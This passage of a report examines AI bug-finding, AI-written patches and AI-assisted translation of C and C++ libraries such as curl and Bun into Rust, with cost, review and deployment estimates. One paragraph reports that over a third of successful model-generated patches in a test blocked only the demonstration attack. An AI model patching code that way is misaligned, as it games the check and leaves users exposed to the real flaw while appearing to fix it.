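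Of the 45 reports, 41 were about real problems, but only 11% were about vulnerabilities. The security firms that Anthropic pays to check findings confirmed 94% of those they reviewed. They count a bug as real even if the maintainers don't plan to fix it, so their figure is a poor guide to how many findings matter to users.

Somebody still has to do this sorting. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) reports that a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) says that some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that fix their own code move faster, and used one of Anthropic's tools to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

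AI can also write patches, with mixed results. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) found that the best agents correctly fixed about 45 of 63 flaws in early 2026, up from 33 for an agent tested in 2025. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a harder test, in which models had to patch six complex vulnerabilities using information that was partly wrong. Only 26% of the patches fixed the flaw without causing other problems.

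noze's *Model-generated patches* adds that over a third of the successful patches in that test blocked only the demonstration attack. In the 16-byte buffer example, such a patch might reject a message of 40 bytes because the demonstration used that length, and still accept one of 41.

### Will the bugs run out?

Firefox's technology chief, Bobby Holley, thinks so. He calls the defects "finite" and says defenders can finally find them all, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*.

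curl shows no sign of it yet. Its release before October's brought the number of vulnerabilities fixed in its history to 215, as Stenberg (2026) reports, and October's added 22. The 81 confirmed in 2026 are therefore about a third of the total for nearly 30 years. Most are minor, and many depend on combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use. The supply of serious bugs may run down long before the supply of reports does, but three "high" flaws since 2021 are too few to show a trend.

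The reports also wear people out. In July, curl's maintainers refused all vulnerability reports so they could recover. Since late October they have handled minor ones in public, hoping that more people will help.

### Attackers have the same tools

An attacker can run the same kind of model on the same public code. VulnCheck found that maintainers had fixed 18 of the flaws on Anthropic's list before Anthropic reported them, presumably because someone else had found them. Some people who find flaws won't report them.

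Patches also give attackers clues. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises the programmer Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn these public clues into working attacks before users have updated. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses flaws that developers have fixed in their main code but not in the version people use. These flaws used to be very hard to find and are now easy to find.

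Some fixes never reach the computers that need them. Staff at a large US power company found a vulnerable copy of curl's library on a Windows computer and asked curl's developers to update it. The developers couldn't, because some other application had installed that copy and only that application's maker could safely replace it.

This is the best argument for removing the whole class of memory errors. Defenders who patch have to fix each flaw before attackers exploit it, while a program in safe Rust has far fewer memory errors to fix. Of the 95 CVEs that Anthropic listed in November, 65 (68%) are labelled as out-of-bounds access or use after free. Anthropic chose the projects, and many are written in C, so this isn't the share for all software. But it is close to the old 70% figure and far from curl's 17%.

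The argument has limits. A translated library also has to reach its users, and the power company would still have had its old copy. One of the 65 flaws, a use after free in the network monitor Suricata, is in a Rust source file and probably involves unsafe code. The other 30 CVEs include forged certificates and login bypasses, and translation would not fix most of them.

Patching is also quicker. curl's developers released a fix for the serious use-after-free bug 29 days after the report, and they took that long partly to avoid new mistakes. Even Bun's unusually fast translation took months to reach a stable release. A project that plans to translate its code has to patch the C version in the meantime, and the bugs it finds can help it decide which parts to translate first.

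### Which defence suits which program

A stable parser, such as an image decoder, is the best candidate for translation because it is small, it reads untrusted files, and differential fuzzing works well on it. If nobody has time to check a translation, a sandbox or Fil-C is a good substitute, because slower image decoding is acceptable in most programs.

Browser engines are too large to translate at once, and users would notice if their browser ran at a quarter of its current speed. Browsers already use sandboxes, and memory tagging adds protection on devices that support it. AI bug-finding is especially worthwhile for browsers because their makers have paid staff to write the fixes and can update most users quickly. Rust makes sense for new code and for parsers within the browser.

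Embedded devices have fewer options. Fil-C doesn't support 32-bit systems, which rules out many small chips, and few of those chips have memory tagging. Owners may never install a patch, so it is best to remove memory errors before the device ships, by translating the code to Rust if Rust supports the chip, by adding bounds annotations, or by choosing a CHERI chip for a new design. Designers also need to plan for crashes, so that a medical pump, for example, stops safely.

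A kernel is the hardest case because it enforces the sandboxes that protect everything else. Fil-C can't compile the Linux kernel, and a failed check in a kernel may stop the whole machine. Memory tagging works where the hardware supports it, as on recent iPhones. Elsewhere, kernel developers mostly have to keep fixing bugs in the old C code, while writing new drivers in Rust and moving risky drivers into separate processes where the design allows it.

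## What would it take to convert the software the world depends on?

In August 2025, Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry proposed the Great Refactor, a plan written for IFP in which a new non-profit would translate 100 million lines of open-source code, mostly C and C++, into Rust before 2030. This would cost about $100 million, with the US government paying $50 million to $75 million and technology companies contributing 30% to 40%. They want a non-profit to do the work because companies have good reasons to secure their own code but much less reason to pay to secure a library that thousands of others also use.

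A library is a good candidate if much widely used software depends on it, it has little money or staff for security and maintenance, and it has enough tests to check a translation. Bradley and Sastry would start with parsers, network protocols and system utilities. One of IFP's examples is dnsmasq, which handles network names and addresses in many home routers and other small devices. In 2017 it had one main maintainer and several buffer overflows, at least one of which let attackers run their own code on the device.

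These criteria are hard to meet together, because a library with one volunteer is unlikely to have tests as thorough as Bun's. The non-profit would have to write many tests itself. Intel's trial suggests that a model could write them cheaply for small libraries.

The plan comes with a list of risks:

- Attackers may switch to other weaknesses, including tricking people.
- Tests may not be enough to show that the Rust code behaves like the original.
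- Organisations may be slow to install the new versions.
- Maintainers may not know Rust well enough to adopt them.

The list doesn't mention that the original libraries keep changing after the translation, which is Stenberg's main objection to the curl rewrites.

Nobody appears to have started the project. In July 2026, IFP's page still said that projects like this one "need people to build them". daily.dev's *AI Code Transforms C to Rust for Safer Software*, a summary of an IEEE Spectrum article, lists finding the $100 million as one of the main challenges.

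### Would it save $2 billion?

IFP estimates that the project would save about $2 billion. It assumes that an exploited vulnerability costs $4.8 million on average, that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities, and that fixing one costs $3,000. Each memory error that the translation removes therefore saves

$4,800,000 × 0.005 + $3,000 = $27,000.

The plan doesn't give the number of memory errors, but the other figures imply it:

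$2 billion ÷ $27,000 ≈ 74,000,

or about 0.7 per thousand lines. Bradley and Sastry may have started from one vulnerability of any kind per thousand lines and taken 70% of that, which gives a saving of about $1.9 billion.

That density is plausible, since Google's historical rate for Android's C and C++ code is about one memory error per thousand lines. However, Google has already fixed many of those errors, and a translation can remove only those that remain. At the density of memory errors that curl's developers confirmed in 2026, 100 million lines would contain about 7,600, and removing them would save about $200 million. These estimates are probably too low, because they count only the errors found in one year.

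The saving depends most on the assumption that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities, which accounts for $24,000 of the $27,000. The plan cites no source for that rate. If attackers exploited only 0.05%, the project would save $400 million. AI could raise the rate by making attacks cheaper, or lower it by helping developers fix flaws sooner.

The damage also varies widely from one vulnerability to another. The assumptions imply about 370 exploited vulnerabilities at an average of $4.8 million each, but IFP puts the clean-up after Heartbleed alone at $500 million or more. Preventing four flaws like Heartbleed would save the full $2 billion. The real saving therefore depends heavily on whether the project picks the few libraries that contain the next such flaws.

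The project could be worthwhile even if the estimate is far too high. At $27,000 per memory error, it would pay for itself by removing about 3,700 errors (one for every 27,000 lines), a twentieth of the number the plan implies. But the Rust versions would have to reach users and not introduce equally expensive mistakes.

### What a line of code costs

Rewriting code by hand usually costs far more. Wallach (2026), who launched DARPA's TRACTOR programme, cited an industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines, or $1,000 per line.

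| Conversion | Cost per line of old code | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, industry estimate | $1,000 | No breakdown |
| Great Refactor, whole budget | $0.98 | Staff, model fees, grants, outside testing, overheads |
| Great Refactor, model fees only | $0.05 | Model fees |
| Bun | $0.31 | Model fees up to the merge |
| curl, November 2026 | $0.05 | What the developer reports spending on the rewrite |

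The curl rewrite cost $8,600 for 185,000 lines, or about 4.6 cents a line. The Great Refactor allows $5 million in model fees for 100 million lines, or 5 cents a line. At Bun's rate, the fees for 100 million lines would be $31 million.

Model fees are a small part of IFP's budget, and the plan would still cost about $93 million without them. About 70% of the budget would pay for 43 staff, including 15 Rust engineers to check the translations. Another $10 million would go to open-source maintainers, and $5 million to outsiders who try to break the new code.

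The figures for Bun and curl leave out most of this work. Bun's figure covers only the work up to the merge, months before the stable release, and neither figure includes an independent audit like the one Canonical commissioned for Ubuntu's Rust utilities. Somebody also has to package a new library, persuade other projects to use it and answer their questions.

Upkeep probably costs the most. IFP budgets $200,000 a year for a Rust engineer, or $280,000 with taxes and benefits. If one such engineer looked after a Rust version of curl, the yearly cost would be

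$280,000 ÷ 185,000 ≈ $1.51 per line of the original C,

about 30 times what the translation cost.

### The two rewrites of curl

jawiggins (2026), in *Urlx*, presented a Rust version of curl that AI agents had written in two runs of 16 hours each. It passes more than 1,300 of curl's tests and has no unsafe code in its core library. It also keeps the C interface of libcurl, the library form of curl, so existing programs should be able to use it unchanged. Its support for HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's main protocol, was untested.

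The $8,600 rewrite followed in November. The agents took a little over three weeks and produced 340,000 lines of Rust.

Stenberg thinks the agents had an easy job because AI models have trained on curl's code for years, its documentation is very good, and thousands of tests show whether a copy works. He thinks these advantages make it possible to reproduce curl as it was at one moment. But curl's developers merged over 300 changes during those three weeks, including the 200 or so bug fixes that the copies lack, and he expects another 200 fixes within a month.

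He attributes those fixes to curl's users, contributors and maintainers, and considers these people more important than the programming language. They have also kept curl's interface stable for decades, so old programs still work with new versions. He writes that a new project might manage this too, but it will take decades to find out.

This is a good argument against switching to a copy that nobody has promised to maintain, but a weaker one for C, because the same people could fix the same bugs in Rust if they were willing to learn it. One reader suggested that C makes some improvements too risky to attempt. Stenberg replied that developers get confidence from good architecture, tests and tools, and that the curl project has never held back a feature because of C. That may be true of curl, but Bun's developers had good tests and tools and still weren't confident enough to merge their memory-leak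 fix in Zig.

AI has made an older version of the problem much smaller. Gergely describes how a team plans a nine-month rewrite, then finds that the original has gained new features. The team eventually has to stop adding features so the rewrite can catch up, and the project may take more than two years. At curl's average of 11 changes a day, a year-long rewrite would miss about 4,000 changes, while the agents' version missed about 300. Catching up once is now fairly easy, but the original keeps changing.

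### Who keeps the new version up to date?

The developers of a Rust copy could have agents translate every change to the original, as Stenberg acknowledges. The model fees would probably be low. If an average change to curl affected 50 lines, a year's changes would total about 200,000 lines, and translating them would cost about $9,300 at the rate of the November rewrite. Small changes may cost more per line, because the model has to read the surrounding code each time.

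Security fixes are a harder problem for such a copy. Most of curl's vulnerabilities aren't memory errors, so a faithful translation is likely to contain them too. When curl's developers publish a fix, they show attackers where to look for the same flaw in the copy. The copy's developers would need to translate, test and release every security fix almost immediately, for as long as people use the copy.

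The structure of the Rust code also affects how easily an agent can apply updates from the C version. If the Rust follows the C closely, as Bun's Rust follows the original Zig, the agent can usually see where a change belongs. If the translator has reorganised the program to suit Rust, the result will be better code, but the part that corresponds to a change in the C may be spread over several places or no longer exist.

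These difficulties disappear if the maintainers adopt the Rust version and stop developing the old one, as Sumner did with Bun. Andreas Kling, who leads the web browser project Ladybird, made a similar decision, which Willison (2026) describes in *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*. Kling used Claude Code and Codex to port part of the browser's JavaScript engine, starting with the code that reads JavaScript programs and prepares them to run. This code is fairly self-contained, and a large public test suite covers it. Kling chose what to port and directed the agents. Toub (2026) reports in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that GitHub moved the program behind its coding agent to 800,000 lines of Rust. That took three months, according to Botmonster Tech.

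In all of these projects, the people who ordered the rewrite already controlled the program and could make the new version official. The Great Refactor would have to persuade hundreds or thousands of independent maintainers instead.

Piecemeal replacement requires less of them. Developers keep the old interface and replace the code behind it one part at a time, so other programs don't have to change. Botmonster Tech reports that Linux, Windows, Android and Git are all keeping their C code and adding Rust around it. This approach doesn't always work. Stenberg explains on daniel.haxx.se that curl's developers spent four years on hyper, an optional Rust component for HTTP, before abandoning it. While both languages are in use, someone has to understand the code on both sides of the boundary between them.

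A large user can also replace a library without its maintainers' help, as Google did with giflib. The GIF format hasn't changed for more than 30 years, so a Rust version needs few updates. The Great Refactor could avoid much of Stenberg's objection by starting with libraries like giflib and leaving busy projects such as curl to their own developers.

Even when a dedicated organisation develops them, replacements take years to reach users. The non-profit ISRG, best known for Let's Encrypt's free web certificates, runs a project that develops memory-safe versions of important software. ISRG (2026) describes 2023 as a time for building tools and 2026 as the year of large-scale deployment. Its version of `sudo`, the command that lets a user act as administrator, became the default in Ubuntu in late 2025. In 2026, ISRG was still looking for adopters for its encryption library, Rustls.

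### Microsoft's research goal

Microsoft's Galen Hunt announced an even larger aim than the Great Refactor's. According to Briefly's *The great programming transformation*, he wrote that he wanted to "eliminate every line of C and C++ from Microsoft by 2030" by combining AI with algorithms. His team's system maps how the parts of a large codebase depend on each other, and AI agents use that map to change the code. The team wants one engineer to be able to convert a million lines in a month.

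Many people took this to mean that Microsoft would rewrite Windows. Hunt then clarified that "Windows is not being rewritten in Rust with AI". SoftwareSeni's *Microsoft's Billion Line Rust Rewrite* quotes him explaining that he posted the message to find like-minded engineers, not to announce a new strategy for Windows or to suggest that Rust was the endpoint. So Microsoft has a research project with an ambitious target, but it hasn't committed to removing C and C++ by 2030.

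That speed is now plausible, since Sumner's agents translated Bun even faster. But translation was only the first part of the work.

Google is more cautious. It has hundreds of millions of lines of C++ and considers rewriting all of them "impractical", according to Bloomberg's *US Pushes Software Developers to Embrace Memory Safe Languages* (2025). Google could easily afford the model fees, but checking the result would be much harder because so many people rely on its products every day.

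### Who will review the code?

IFP expects human review to take longer than translation, but its budget doesn't allow for much of it. If the 15 Rust engineers checked 100 million lines over five years, working 230 days a year, each would have to cover

100,000,000 ÷ (15 × 5 × 230) ≈ 5,800 lines a day.

At Hunt's target speed, one engineer would have to check about 100 lines a minute, and nobody can read unfamiliar code carefully that fast. The Rust version may also be longer than the C original, as it was for curl.

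People could therefore review only the riskiest code, such as unsafe blocks and functions that the tests barely reach. IFP hopes that automated checks can cover most of the rest, partly because of research comparing how well models judge work with how well they produce it. Bun's AI reviewers caught serious mistakes but missed the assertion whose meaning changed in Rust. Differential fuzzing and proofs are better at finding such differences, but skilled people have to set them up.

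Rust experts are harder to find than C++ experts. IFP quotes a software company's claim that C++ programmers outnumber Rust programmers a thousand to one, though that is marketing rather than a measurement. It is harder still to find someone who knows both Rust and the library being converted. The existing maintainers know the library best, but many have little time to spare. For example, Willison quotes Stenberg as saying that curl gets security reports at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day on average.

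The planned grants would help some of the maintainers. The budget of $2 million a year would pay 20 of them $100,000 each, but 100 million lines of code could easily include more than a thousand libraries.

Better tools would reduce the need for reviewers. Daws (2026) reports in *Canonical backs Bristol PhD to automate C to Rust translation* that Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, is paying for research at the University of Bristol on translating Ubuntu's security tools from C to Rust. The project will take three years, and a UK public funder is matching Canonical's money, according to Slashdot's *Canonical is Funding a PhD to Automate C to Rust Translation* (2026). The project's final results may come too late for a programme due to finish before 2030.

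### What the US government asks for

The US government encourages companies to move to memory-safe languages but doesn't require it. CISA and FBI's *Product Security Bad Practices* (2025) calls it dangerous to start new products for critical infrastructure in C or C++ when a memory-safe language could be used instead. It also asks makers of existing products to publish a memory-safety roadmap by the end of 2025, unless support for the product ends before 2030. A roadmap is a plan for removing memory errors from the most important code first, such as code that handles network traffic or encryption.

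In June 2025, CISA and the NSA published a joint guide to memory-safe languages. It warns that rewriting existing code will often be impractical, according to CPO Magazine, and recommends using these languages for new code and high-risk parts such as file parsers. The guide predates the AI rewrites of 2026, so it may now be too pessimistic about the cost of rewriting, but its advice on where to start still makes sense.

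The government has since loosened its rules for buying software. Agencies used to need a signed statement from each supplier that it followed secure development practices. The White House dropped this requirement in January 2026 and now lets each agency set its own, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). The White House's new memo, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), refers agencies to existing guides on secure development and on listing a product's components.

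IFP wanted purchasing rules to favour memory-safe software, which would give companies a reason to adopt the translated libraries. An individual agency can still ask for memory-safe software, but a supplier that sells to many agencies has less reason to change its code if only one or two ask.

Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord ran CISA's earlier campaign to make companies design safer products, and helped persuade hundreds of them to sign a pledge. Both now work outside government, and *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that they want to continue this work through a new organisation.

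### Devices that never get an update

A finished translation protects only the computers that run it. If dnsmasq's maintainer adopted a Rust version, it would reach a home router only after the manufacturer built it into new firmware (the router's built-in software) and somebody installed the update. Many manufacturers stop updating a model after a few years, and the Rust compiler may not support the router's processor.

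Suppose none of the routers now in use ever gets the new version, and owners replace a tenth of the remaining old ones each year. After five years, the share still running the C version would be

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%.

Large organisations can update their computers more easily, but they first have to find the copies of a library hidden inside other products. Few companies list the open-source code they use, according to CyberScoop. After attackers began exploiting a flaw in the Java library Log4j in 2021, CISA and private companies spent months finding and fixing the affected software. A Rust replacement for a library with no known flaw would probably spread much more slowly, because there would be no emergency to motivate the work.

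The $2 billion estimate does not account for systems that never receive the Rust versions. If only half of the affected systems ever received them, the project would save roughly half as much. Libraries used in routers and other long-lived devices should be converted early, because more of these devices enter use with the old C code every year that conversion is delayed.
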